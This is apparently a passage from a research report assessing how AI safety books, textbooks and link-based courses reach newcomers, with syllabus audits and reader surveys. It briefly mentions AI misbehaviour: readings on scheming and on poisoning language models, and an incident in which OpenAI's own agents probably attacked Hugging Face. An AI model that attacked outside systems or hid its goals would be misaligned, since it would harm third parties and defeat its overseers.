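| The copy reaches someone who doesn't already have one | 80% | 95% | 8,000 to 9,500 | Assumed |
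| That person opens it | 40% | 80% | 3,200 to 7,600 | Assumed |
| They finish it | 5% | 40% | 160 to 3,040 | Measured on other books: Scribd's health readers in Publishers Weekly (low), the less-finished books in ArtsJournal (high) |
| They are a newcomer | 2% | 20% | 3 to 608 | Assumed |

The first row allows for supporters who buy extra copies to help the book onto the bestseller list, or as gifts for households that already have one. The high estimate for finishing is below 70% because ArtsJournal describes books that reach that rate as well above the norm, and plot-driven novels tend to do best. The newcomer rate is a guess at the share of finishers who are newcomers. It should be higher than their share of buyers, because someone about to start a course on AI safety has more reason to finish the book than someone who saw it at an airport.

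The rates are unlikely to be all low or all high. Taking the square root of the low total times the high total gives a middle estimate of about 700 finishers, about 44 of them newcomers. The 44 is too rough to quote as a finding, but it is useful for seeing where better information would help. The high and low estimates differ by a factor of ten for the newcomer share, eight for the finishing rate, and only two for the opening rate. Asking 200 readers who they are and whether they finished would narrow the range a lot, whereas an exact sales figure from the publisher would barely help.

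The same rates also allow a comparison with a smaller, more selective scheme. If a campus group gives one copy each to 300 newcomers, the rows for duplicate copies and for newcomers no longer apply, and between 6 and 96 of the students finish the book, with a middle value of 24. That is more than half as many newcomers as the bookshop edition reached, with 3% as many copies. The comparison depends heavily on the guess that few people who finish a trade book are newcomers, and on students opening free books as readily as buyers open theirs. It also leaves out other effects a trade book may have, such as persuading voters.

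### Reading by the chapter

Many people who teach from books would say that completion is the wrong standard. Tamblyn argued on the Publishers Weekly panel that a nonfiction reader might get what they need from a small part of a book and be perfectly satisfied. The Jellybooks article on Publetariat likewise says that people skip between chapters in nonfiction and textbooks, which they don't do with novels. On this view, some of the 95% of Scribd's health readers who never finished had stopped reading to use the exercise plan they'd found.

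For assigned textbooks, completion should be measured by how many students finish the assigned part, not the whole book. If an instructor assigns three of the eight chapters in Hendrycks's textbook to a class of 30, and 18 students read all three but none read the other five, the completion rate is 60% for the assigned part and zero for the whole book.

A completion rate is weaker evidence about people who choose the book themselves, because it can't separate readers who found what they wanted in a few chapters from readers who gave up. Records of visits to each chapter often can. If a thousand people open an online textbook and visits fall steadily from the first chapter to the last, most of them were trying to read it through and stopped. If chapter six gets more readers than chapter two, people are coming for particular subjects. It would be even better to ask readers at the start which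 chapters they mean to read, so that each person's reading can be compared with their own plan.

Dipping into a textbook also weakens the case for books over lists of links. Someone who reads only chapter six loses most of the benefit of the textbook's order. They still get consistent terms and an editor's selection, but they are using the textbook much as they would use a good reading list, and a funder could have paid for that instead.

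## University courses: is a safety textbook assigned?

Assigned textbooks are easier to track than reading at home, which leaves little evidence. Instructors normally put the textbooks they assign on the syllabus, and many syllabi are public. Anyone can therefore check for adoption by listing what a course assigns and counting the books, though this doesn't show whether students do the reading.

### How to audit a syllabus

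An auditor first has to separate courses from programmes that look like them, because student groups publish week-by-week reading lists under a university's name. MIT AI Alignment posts its reading group's curriculum at an MIT web address, and BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, has a numbered syllabus for its policy fellowship. Neither is a credit course, so both lists belong in a count of training programmes.

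The auditor then codes every item as a safety textbook, another textbook, a trade book, a paper, a post or a video, and notes whether the course assigns a whole book or only a chapter. In the counts below, papers include research reports and the long technical articles that AI companies publish on their own sites, and posts include anything written for a blog or forum.

It's harder to tell what students have to read, but the grading rules help. Weekly quizzes in CS120, Stanford's introduction to AI safety (2025), cover the required readings and include optional ones only if a lecture discussed them. Princeton's COS 598A (2025) gives students weekly lists of suggested papers to choose from. Each student joins two debates about papers and writes at least four responses to readings, so six papers could cover both tasks, though students also comment on the papers their classmates debate. A list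 like this needs its own code, because "required" would greatly overstate what any one student reads and "optional" would suggest that students could skip every paper.

### Twelve courses

Nine web searches, eight in English and one in French, found the twelve courses discussed here. Each search used the name of a university or the title of a textbook. The courses run between 2025 and 2027 and include some in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and India.

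The table covers two of these courses. Its counts include every item on nine weekly lists from Princeton, leaving out repeats, and on three from Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course that labels some items as pre-reading.

| Kind of reading | Harvard, pre-reading | Harvard, other items | Princeton University, suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety textbook, whole or part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other textbook, whole or part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
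| Trade book, whole or part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper or research report | 8 | 18 | 110 |
| Blog or forum post | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Anything else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 26 | 118 |

The three items under "anything else" are a presentation, an interactive simulation and a court document. The nearest thing to a book is Joe Carlsmith's long report on scheming (AI systems that hide their real goals), which Harvard lists but does not label as pre-reading.

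Two more courses rely on papers. Stanford's CS120 "builds mainly on technical AI research papers", and Stanford (2024) described it in the same words a year earlier. A self-learner working through the course reports in *Your AI safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline* that the first week's reading was a 2021 paper by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz. *AI Safety Seminar* (2025) pairs each session with one research paper, such as a 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues on supervising strong learners.

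UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* assigns reading every week and bases 5% of the grade on a log of one-paragraph summaries, but it names no main textbook. A course at ENS certainly uses a safety textbook, and a seminar at the University of Freiburg may use one.

The other five courses stay uncoded:

- IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists 17 lecture topics, two exams and two programming assignments, but no readings.
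- University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) is an early announcement of a lecture course for master's students, and promises more details later.
- RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* (2025) takes up to 20 students, who work in pairs on a topic.
- CISPA's *AI Safety* is a seminar at a German research centre for information security, covering technical, ethical and social questions.
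- Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a graduate course for 2026–27, organised by a mathematics institute in Toronto.

Four of the twelve courses use papers as their main reading, one uses a safety textbook, and the other seven could use either, so between one and eight have a safety textbook as their main text. Emailing the instructors of the seven unclear courses would probably settle the number.

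The sample also leaves out courses that keep their reading lists behind a login, courses in languages other than English and French, and courses that teach safety under another name, such as "trustworthy machine learning". The searches found no syllabus for a for-credit course at Berkeley or Cambridge. But searching by textbook title should make courses that assign a safety textbook easier to find than those that don't, so the sample is unlikely to understate adoption by much among courses with public reading lists.

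### The Center for AI Safety's textbook

The Freiburg seminar in winter 2025/26 has the same title as Hendrycks's textbook. Its organisers, Joschka Boedecker and Shengchao Yan, describe safe AI as an interdisciplinary question that goes beyond technical problems, much as Hendrycks does when he introduces his book. These similarities are probably not a coincidence, but an instructor can borrow a book's title and outline and still assign papers on each topic, so the seminar counts as a candidate, not an adoption.

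The textbook's home page lists no universities that use it. This is weak evidence that few do, since a publisher has good reason to advertise adoptions. CeSIA, for example, advertises the universities that use the *AI Safety Atlas*.

### The Atlas at ENS and UBC

CeSIA's total of about 150 university students a year consists of about 100 at ENS in Paris and its sister school ENS Paris-Saclay, and 30 to 50 in each cohort at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. CeSIA says course organisers chose the Atlas on merit, with very little marketing, and that the institutions keep using it semester after semester.

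At ENS, though, the people who chose the Atlas were also writing it. Salle and Segerie write in *AI Safety 101* that they taught master's students there in ten two-hour sessions, drawing on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, and then started on the corresponding textbook. CeSIA also announced that it was adapting its accredited courses at ENS and in the MVA, a French master's programme, into a textbook. The MVA course consists of seven two-hour sessions and a project, according to AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*. The searches found no page about the course from ENS or the MVA, so these details come only from the people who teach it.

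The 100 students belong in a funder's count of the Atlas's readers, since they are newcomers with an assigned textbook, whoever wrote it. But a funder can learn little from them about whether other instructors would adopt the book, because people who write a textbook from their own lectures can be expected to teach from it.

The UBC students are probably not in a credit course. One of the UBC entries on the AI Safety Atlas list is a seven-week reading group, and UBC AI Safety is a student group. Its organisers report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that more than 50 people took part in its programmes in the first academic year, which fits CeSIA's figure for a cohort. UBC's list of its AI-related courses, updated in September 2026, can't rule out a credit course, because UBC warns that some courses may be missing.

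The UBC AI Safety Club also uses readings other than the Atlas. Its *F2025* (2025) announces a meeting on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. The recommended reading was a short primer from BlueDot Impact, and seven people attended. This was one meeting of a group devoted to technical papers, so other UBC programmes may well have continued with the Atlas.

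If the UBC cohorts are student programmes, the Atlas has no confirmed use in a credit course taught by anyone outside its own team.

### The survey from Shibaura Institute of Technology

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (*Beyond Prompting*, 2026) surveyed AI safety teaching through public syllabi and course pages before designing a course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan. They summarised six offerings from around the world and three from Japan, a selection they call illustrative and not exhaustive. For each offering they recorded the level, the orientation, how it was taught and assessed, and how much structured technical practice students got, such as attacking a model or replicating a paper.

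The paper found that the international university courses combined machine learning basics, safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and some work on evaluating systems. The Japanese courses focused more on ethics and general AI literacy. A few of the ratings need checking, because according to the text a Princeton seminar had coding projects, but the table rates its technical practice as "limited", which the key defines as little or none.

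Tan and colleagues didn't count readings by kind, so their survey can't show what share of courses use a textbook. Their summaries of teaching and assessment mention lectures, readings, projects, essays and presentations, but not textbooks. However, the summaries are short and could easily have left textbooks out.

Their own course is more informative. The 2024 course had 35 students, met for three and a half hours a week over seven weeks, and involved no programming. Outside class, small groups read suggested articles and blogs, discussed them, and kept notes. The grade came from attendance (20%), a midterm presentation (30%), and a final presentation and report (50%), so students could do well without reading everything.

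Nineteen students answered the end-of-course survey, and 84% of them were satisfied with the course. They asked for more coding or demonstrations, fewer or deeper guest lectures, more specific cases, and more structured discussion. Tan and colleagues don't report any requests for a textbook. The instructors also noticed that students who knew little machine learning struggled in the early weeks. An introductory textbook could help these students, but the instructors plan to use two or three short videos and a quiz instead.

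### Trade books in other departments

Trade books may be assigned more often outside computer science. Open Syllabus, a non-profit, collects syllabi from many universities and counts how many list a given title. An auditor could look up *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* there, but should sort the courses by department before using the totals, because many of the courses that assign these books are in ethics or policy.

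Courses on AI policy can be hard to place in a single department. Stanford, for example, lists its course on governing AI under law, computer science, communication and political science. A law student who reads a chapter of *Superintelligence* for such a course may not be a newcomer to AI safety, because they may never have any other contact with the field.

Syllabus counts also don't measure how many students read a book. A course that sets one chapter counts the same as a course that sets the whole book. Princeton's lists would add one to the count for each of 118 works, although a student could complete the debates and written responses using only six of them. Lifetime totals favour older books, so the most useful figure for each book would be the number of AI safety courses in the last two years that require at least one chapter of it.

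### Why instructors choose papers

Earlier courses may not have assigned a safety textbook simply because none existed. The instructor of a winter 2024 alignment course wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that, as far as they knew, this was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. The Harvard course began in September 2025, after the Center for AI Safety had put its textbook online, so the lack of a textbook can't explain that case.

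The range of topics doesn't explain it either. While planning the course, the Harvard instructor, Boaz Barak, asked forum readers for ideas in *Call for suggestions*. He said he hoped to cover misuse, arms races and loss of control, and to draw lessons from fields such as aviation safety. Hendrycks's book covers many of the same topics, including AI races and safety engineering.

The purpose of the course is a better explanation. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant describes a research seminar in which students learned to replicate important papers and produce new research. Applicants had to reproduce a published result before they could enrol, and the midterm was to recreate one of five papers. The teaching assistant argues that universities are well placed to test how robust published results are and where they fail. To test a result,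 students need the original methods rather than a textbook summary.

Princeton's debates also depend on papers. One student presents a paper, two defend it and two criticise it, much as reviewers do for a scientific conference. A textbook chapter that surveys other people's work has no experiment of its own to criticise, though students could still debate it.

A reading list also lets an instructor set opposing views side by side. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, a set of students' notes, describes how the first week of Harvard's course paired two contrasting accounts of where AI is heading, one of them by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A list is easy to revise, too. At Stanford, the instructor can change the readings up to 14 days before a class, whereas even an online textbook changes only when its writers update it.

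Harvard's students seem to have been happy without a textbook. In the official evaluation from Harvard (2025), 35 students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department. The 21 of 69 students who answered a separate questionnaire described the papers as interesting and well chosen. Their complaints were mostly about late instructions and materials spread over several websites. The head teaching assistant wanted slightly stricter enforcement of the reading, but that would have been necessary with a textbook too.

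### Where a textbook might fit

The arguments for a textbook come mostly from people who produce teaching material. When the Center for AI Safety launched an earlier course on machine learning safety, it argued that universities were more likely to teach a course that came with lectures, readings and assignments. It added in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* that most existing material assumed readers unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, which many machine learning researchers are not. Hendrycks's textbook is meant, according to its abstract, to consolidate scattered knowledge, make the core ideas more precise and lower the barriers to entry. The UBC organiser quoted by CeSIA calls the Atlas the best systematic and concise introduction he knows, but CeSIA chose which testimonials to print.

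These benefits matter most to beginners, but most of the courses with known readings are for people with some background. Harvard's course requires the basics of machine learning, fluency with proofs and the ability to train a simple neural network, so its students don't need the introduction to deep learning in Hendrycks's book. The head teaching assistant doubted that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates.

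By contrast, *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes a course planned for students who had no idea how AI works and no strong background in philosophy. It combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of technology, partly to avoid copying the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. The course ran in autumn 2023, before the Center for AI Safety launched its textbook. Similar courses today are much more likely to assign a safety textbook than a research seminar is, but a search for courses called "AI safety" will miss some of them.

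A course built on papers can still include a textbook on one of its topics. The fairness section of *CS 281 Ethics of AI* (2025) starts with the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, followed by individual papers. All the readings on that list are optional, but the instructors evidently thought the book was the best place to start.

On Princeton's reading lists, a chapter of a safety textbook would have to compete with survey papers. The week on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, begins with a paper on the field's open problems, and the week on alignment includes another on the limitations of training AI with human feedback. Such papers are free, give students an overview, and have specialists in the topic among their authors. Someone planning a textbook for such courses could show an instructor a draft chapter alongside the survey paper she now assigns and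 ask which she would choose.

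## Fellowships, bootcamps and online courses: what participants are given to read

Training programmes can't use exams or course credit to make people read, so organisers rely on a weekly discussion that is awkward to join without having done the reading. The large online courses are free, and many participants take them alongside a job or a degree.

### How a facilitated course uses reading

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a six-week course that takes about five hours a week. Participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion led by an expert. People with enough free time can take the same course in six days. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, built around Hendrycks's textbook, has the same weekly hours over nine weeks, followed by a four-week project. According to AI Safety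 Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, BlueDot's earlier eight-week course also had the same weekly hours and was followed by a four-week project. The course built around a textbook therefore takes no more time per week than the courses that assign links.

The discussion works only if enough of the group has read the material, so some organisers check for this. Lili, Kambar and Dennis (2026), in *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*, ask participants to spend 30 to 45 minutes on a written exercise and paste it into a shared document before the meeting, where the group works from the answers. Someone who hasn't done the reading can still bluff an answer, but that takes more effort than staying quiet on a video call.

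Other groups have dropped homework, as MIT's reading group did. AI Safety UCI, a student programme at the University of California, Irvine, holds eight weekly meetings for reading and discussion, each lasting an hour and a half to two hours, with dinner. If participants spend half of each meeting reading, they read for six to eight hours in total. The Center for AI Safety's course allows 16 to 24 hours for its eight weeks of content. A group like Irvine's could read a few pages of a textbook at each meeting, but not a chapter.

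### One week of links

The second week of BlueDot Impact's technical course is about training AI models to behave safely. *Unit 2* opens with four pieces on choosing the data a model learns from, followed by three on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. The last three core items, grouped as "more safety techniques", are broader. The times for whole parts come from the course outline in *Unit 1* and presumably include the written exercises.

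| Part of the week | Core items | Core items take | Whole part takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding AI "good" data | What is input data filtration in AI safety?; Deep Ignorance; Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering; A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size | 35 min | 50 min |
| Teaching AI right from wrong | The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd; A simple technical explanation of RLH(AI)F; Problems with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF) for AI safety | 35 min | 1 h 10 min |
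| More safety techniques | An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security; Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?; Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions | 25 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Total | 10 items | 1 h 35 min | 3 h 25 min |

The core items average less than ten minutes each, and BlueDot lists another ten as optional. The total of 3 hours 25 minutes is more than the two to three hours BlueDot advertises. The four later units are shorter, taking between 2 hours 35 minutes and 2 hours 50 minutes each if participants pick one option where the outline offers several.

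BlueDot Impact's estimated reading times can also be very inaccurate. In January 2026, it allowed 15 minutes for the three items on human feedback. It now allows 35 minutes for the same three titles, so either the items have become longer or the first estimate was much too low.

Judging by their titles, none of the week's 20 items is a chapter of Hendrycks's textbook or of the *AI Safety Atlas*, although the Atlas team had hoped BlueDot would adopt its text.

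### One week of a textbook

The Center for AI Safety's course uses its first session for introductions. That leaves eight sessions for the textbook's eight chapters, so participants probably read one chapter a week, or about 62 pages on average.

"Single Agent Safety" is the chapter closest in subject to BlueDot's second week. According to the contents list in the Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects*, it has sections on monitoring, robustness, alignment, systemic safety, and how safety relates to general capabilities. Participants read one author's explanation rather than the ten pieces that BlueDot's participants read.

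To read an average chapter in two to three hours, a participant has two to three minutes per page. That is enough for plain prose but barely enough for the chapter on game theory, and participants also have to watch the Center for AI Safety's lecture videos in the same hours. At that speed, BlueDot's 95 minutes of core items would be 33 to 49 pages. If the Center for AI Safety assigns whole chapters, its participants have more to read each week than BlueDot's, and many of them probably skim. They can also get the certificate without reading much, because it requires only attendance and a project.

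*Reflections on Lens Academy* describes a six-week online programme on AI risk whose introductory course appears to use a trade book as its main resource. The programme's organisers say the book isn't perfect but makes a fairly compelling introductory case that AI could take over. They will probably add other resources, especially on who works in AI safety and what participants could do next. A list of links can easily supply this information, which a trade book is likely to leave out.

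### How many people take courses built on a textbook

Smith (2025) wrote in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a mailing-list post of 27 June, that the Center for AI Safety had used Hendrycks's book to teach over 500 students through its virtual course. Smith managed the programme, so he was in a position to know. The total covers about a year, since the first course began in July 2024. He didn't say whether the 500 had enrolled, attended or finished.

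The course continued after that, and Edson's *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* advertised a cohort from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. The website for Hendrycks's textbook now promotes the abridged version on Coursera, which people can take without a group or facilitator.

BlueDot's total is much larger, at more than 10,000 people since 2022. It isn't directly comparable, because it covers more years and includes courses on other subjects, such as biosecurity.

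The *AI Safety Atlas* has the most complicated figures. CeSIA says it has "directly reached" more than 1,000 students in universities and training programmes. It also breaks the number down:

| Part | Students | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | About 150 | A year |
| ML4Good, a series of short bootcamps | 250 | A year |
| AI Safety Collab, a course shared by local groups | 300+ | The second quarter of 2025 |
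| AI Safety Collab, later | 1,000+ | Planned growth |
| AI Safety India | None given | A course due to start in mid-2025 |

The first three rows add up to about 700. CeSIA gives its 550 or more students in training programmes as an annual figure, but more than half come from a single quarter at AI Safety Collab. To get from 700 to 1,000, CeSIA must have counted students from earlier years, some of the planned growth, or something it doesn't list. Counting earlier years would be reasonable for a total of everyone reached so far, but the headline and its parts would then measure different things.

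The AI Safety Collab figure also has problems. The AI Safety Atlas's list of courses describes a "record-breaking" AI Safety Collab cohort of 236 people. A cohort of 300 would have broken that record, so the figure of 300 may include people who signed up but never attended. In a round that began in August 2025, AI Safety Collab used the Atlas for its technical track and BlueDot's material for its governance track. If it split the earlier round the same way, some of the 236 participants read BlueDot's material instead of the Atlas.

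With 236 in place of 300, a fair estimate is that about 640 people were assigned the Atlas in a year around 2025, if AI Safety Collab ran one cohort of that size. At the 63% completion rate AI Safety Collab reported for earlier rounds, about 149 of the 236 would have finished the course, and people can finish a course without finishing its readings.

An earlier claim by the Atlas team has a similar flaw. In its 2025 application on Manifund, the team said that over 400 students had used its materials "in just six months". It listed 250 students for ML4Good, 100 for the courses at ENS, 80 for AI Safety Collab and 30 to 50 for UBC, a total of 460 to 480. But the two largest numbers were yearly rates, so the 400 seems to cover roughly a year.

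AI Safety Collab has since grown, though perhaps not as planned. Its organisers report on the Better Futures Fellowship page that their various courses have had over 1,000 participants across 11 rounds. That could be an average of only about 90 a round, and the total includes people who never used the Atlas.

### What AI Safety Collab assigns now

Early in 2026, AI Safety Collab ran a shorter course on the Atlas, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. The previous summer's course had lasted eight weeks, with an optional project afterwards. Reading all 600 pages of the Atlas in four weeks would mean 150 pages a week, so the organisers must have assigned a selection. They gave the completion rate in recent cohorts as 54%, down from the 63% they had reported in 2025. The shorter course can't have caused the drop, because they published the 54% figure before it began, but the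 drop may be one reason they shortened the course.

The same organisers then designed the Better Futures Fellowship, which is about making the future go well if humanity survives. It draws on research from the Forethought Institute instead of a textbook. Lili and colleagues say they capped the core reading, which ranges from about 49 to 63 minutes a week, and moved everything else to an optional list. The fellowship is for people who already know the field, so it hasn't replaced the Atlas for newcomers. But the organisers had already run many courses when they chose to require about an hour of reading a week.

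### The case against a patchwork of links

In their first application on Manifund, Segerie and his co-writers object that the posts in link-based courses lead to further links and use inconsistent terms. When an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, one writer calls it specification gaming, another reward hacking and a third proxy gaming. A newcomer who meets all three can't tell whether they are the same idea. This also happens with ideas that philosophers, mathematicians and economists have each developed in their own terms. The applicants say they have seen researchers who took such courses waste time in discussions because of this confusion.

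The Center for AI Safety made a related point when it launched its earlier course on machine learning safety. It argued that researchers have to understand existing work before they can add to it, and that this is very hard to do from a bare list of posts and papers. It used this to argue for curated courses, and praised the link-based AI Safety Fundamentals for filling "a huge hole". Its criticism therefore applies more to a bare list than to one that an editor has chosen, ordered and supplied with exercises.

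The Atlas team's best numbers are on dropout and come from Markov, the textbook's main writer, who took part in five AI Safety Fundamentals groups as a participant or facilitator. He found that half of the participants had usually left by week four, and that often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still came regularly at the end. Participants mostly complained that they couldn't keep up, or that the reading took far longer than the organisers had said.

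If about 79% of members return each week, the formula used for the *Superintelligence* group leaves half of them in week four and about 20% in week eight, or two people out of 10 to 12. A steady loss like this is more likely to come from a constant burden than from one bad reading.

That burden could come from the links or from five hours a week of unpaid evening work. AI Safety Collab's completion rates of 54% and 63% are much higher than the 17 to 30% who lasted in Markov's groups. However, AI Safety Collab's rates may include people who used BlueDot's governance material, and completing a course may require less than attending regularly to the end. A fair test would have the same organisers run both designs in the same season.

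The Atlas team reported that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred an early version of its textbook to BlueDot's materials, but didn't publish the number of answers or the wording of the question. A small sample wouldn't matter much, since even 18 people out of 20 would be a clear majority. It matters more that the team doesn't say whether those people had read both, and that Segerie had taught at six of the bootcamps. Participants may have been reluctant to tell a teacher that they preferred someone else's text.

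A single text doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In its 2025 application, the team said that students got the most out of connections between concepts, and admitted that its early chapters had too few of them. Readers rated those chapters 3.7 out of 5 on average and the newer ones 4.2. The team's target was 4.5.

Organisers have their own reasons to want a textbook. Camille Berger, who co-led the seminar at ENS, commented on Manifund that the Atlas's facilitation guide spared her most of the hard work by supplying questions for the class. The Atlas team also cites a 2024 review in which facilitators from 13 university groups asked for printed materials and discussion guides. Ryan Kidd, who gave the project its first grant on Manifund, thought that student groups needed more "plug-and-play" curricula. A link-based course can also come with a guide and a printed pack, so part of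 the Atlas's appeal to organisers has little to do with its being a book.

### The case for links

A list of links is quick to update. BlueDot's introductory course covers the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. The syllabus in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* already includes a part on responding to the attack. BlueDot has also replaced a unit since March, when the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* still had a week on "Defence in Depth". The new fourth week covers strategies for the transition to AGI, including slowing it down.

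Rewriting a textbook takes longer. The Atlas team estimates that upgrading one section takes at least 20 hours. At three to five sections a chapter, that is at least 60 to 100 hours per chapter and 540 to 900 hours for all nine. The team called it "a big risk" that the text would go out of date faster than they could revise it. These estimates are for thorough rewriting, though, and adding a paragraph about a recent incident to an online book is quick. Funding also contributes to the difference, since BlueDot has raised $71 million and the Atlas had one full-time worker in 2025.

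Links also make it easier to give participants a choice. Richard Ngo, who compiled the original AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, told people who already knew a reading to pick a substitute from that week's further readings. BlueDot now builds options into the week itself. In its technical course, participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and study how that company tests for safety. A textbook can offer optional chapters, but they come from the same author and usually express the same opinions.

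Links expose participants to original sources less than one might expect. In BlueDot's week on training, the research paper *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* is optional, while *A simple technical explanation of RLH(AI)F* is core. The research papers on debate between AI systems are optional too. Some core items, such as *Deep Ignorance*, do seem to present research directly. But a participant who reads only that week's core items spends much of the time on explanations written for learners, as a textbook reader does, although the original paper is one click away.

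The Atlas team acknowledged these strengths in its 2025 application, which says that BlueDot does "a great job" of curating existing explanations and that Segerie's own writing is in BlueDot's interpretability curriculum.

### A textbook written to fit someone else's course

The Atlas began as an attempt to combine the two designs. Segerie and his co-writers took its structure from AI Safety Fundamentals so that groups could replace a week's links with a chapter. They expected this to work outside BlueDot too, because most AI safety courses were built around the same syllabus. Groups in Germany and Russia made the swap without telling the writers, who found out when some of the groups thanked them. Hoogland and Manji similarly wrote in their *Preface* that they hoped their own online textbook would become the basis of several courses, including AI Safety Fundamentals.

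The plan depended on BlueDot keeping its syllabus. BlueDot has since replaced the eight-week alignment course with six units that divide the material differently, so a book that followed the old weeks no longer matches the course. Groups that copy BlueDot's list can copy the new one. *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)*, for example, is an eight-week seminar that adapts two of BlueDot's current courses. A textbook writer would be safer organising the chapters by subject and publishing a separate table that matches them to each year's courses.

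### Before a research fellowship

Research fellowships train people who are past the introductory stage, so the reading they expect of applicants shows which introduction they trust. MATS is a ten-week fellowship that pairs people with mentors from AI companies and research groups. In an earlier reading list on AI safety strategy, MATS assumed the average participant should already have completed the alignment course from AI Safety Fundamentals. That course is link-based, and so is the strategy list, which gives a reading time for each link and starts with a 13-minute piece by the writer Holden Karnofsky. The list's compilers said they weren't confident it was the best possible version.

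ARENA, a bootcamp for research engineers, surveys participants at the start and end on how competent they feel in the skills it teaches. Those skills are technical, so reading a book on AI risk beforehand may do little to raise a newcomer's ratings. BlueDot says its technical course makes people strong candidates for destinations including SPAR, another research programme. BlueDot has an interest in saying so, but it also reports that its alumni have gone on to MATS, ARENA and SPAR.

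In its first application, the Atlas team suggested a narrower use for its book, with the interpretability chapter serving as preliminary reading for ARENA or for people joining MATS to work on interpretability. The subject is hard to get into, so fellows might welcome a good introduction. If they did, a fellowship would need only one up-to-date chapter, and a funder could pay for it without funding the other eight.

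## What people in the field say they read first

A programme's reading list shows what an organiser chose. Finding out which reading people credit means asking them, and their answers depend on the question. Few people say they first came across the ideas in a book, but several times as many name a book when they can list everything that helped them get involved.

The biggest surveys cover effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Reducing the risk from AI is one of its causes, and many people in AI safety know the movement. But most of the survey answers are about how people found effective altruism, and some of those people became interested in AI only years later.

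### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, invited 242 people to complete a questionnaire, and 217 did. Its advisers had nominated people whose careers looked especially promising and who had mostly come to their attention since mid-2017. The advisers worked in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and other fields, so only some of the 217 worked on AI. The foundation offered each person $200 to complete the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours.

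Nine in ten people replied, so the missing replies can't have changed the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have. The foundation wanted people who knew effective altruism, or someone in its circle, well enough not to find such personal questions odd. Anyone who had learned about AI safety from a book and knew nobody in that circle was unlikely to be invited.

The answers are also old. Half of the respondents had come across the ideas by about 2015, and Rose, who ran the survey for the foundation, thinks most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018. *Superintelligence* was out by then, but *Human Compatible* and both safety textbooks came later. The survey shows how one generation entered the field, and newcomers in 2026 have far more to choose from.

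Open Philanthropy asked people to describe in their own words how they first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's work on threats to human survival. A staff member tagged each answer with up to three sources, though most needed only one. Personal contact was the most common source, cited by about a quarter of respondents.

About 4% of respondents, eight or nine people, first met the ideas in a class at school or university. Nearly all the classes were university philosophy courses, and two respondents had taken the one Peter Singer taught at Princeton. Even fewer people had started with Bostrom's work. With such small numbers the order could easily be chance, but at most eight of the 217 respondents first met the ideas through Bostrom, which is low for a group chosen partly for its interest in the long-run future.

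The tagging rules affect how well books do. If a friend had recommended a book, Open Philanthropy tagged the book unless the friend had been central to the experience, in which case it tagged the friend. About 36% of first exposures involved another person in some way, but only about 26% received the personal-contact tag. So in about one in ten first exposures, somebody had pointed the respondent to the source that was tagged. Another rule lowered the count for books. If someone had read Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which predates effective altruism by decades, and discovered the movement separately years later, Open Philanthropy did not tag them as having come through Singer.

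### Four measures of influence

Open Philanthropy also wanted to know what had mattered most to people, whenever they came across it. It measured this in four ways:

1. Respondents brainstormed everything since their teens that had made them likely to do more good than people of similar background and ability, and then chose the four most important factors. This produced 867 entries, and an item's score was its share of them.
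2. Staff went back to the brainstorming answers and counted how many respondents had mentioned each item at all.
3. Respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with the same points deducted for hindering. An item's score was its share of all the points.
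4. Respondents chose up to three items from the list as their biggest influences. An item's score was its share of these choices.

The foundation calculated each measure twice, once treating everyone equally and once giving each respondent a weight for how much good their career seemed likely to do. For the points, the weighted share of item i is

Σᵣ wᵣsᵣᵢ ÷ Σⱼ Σᵣ wᵣsᵣⱼ

where sᵣᵢ is the number of points respondent r gave item i, wᵣ is that respondent's weight, and j runs over all the items.

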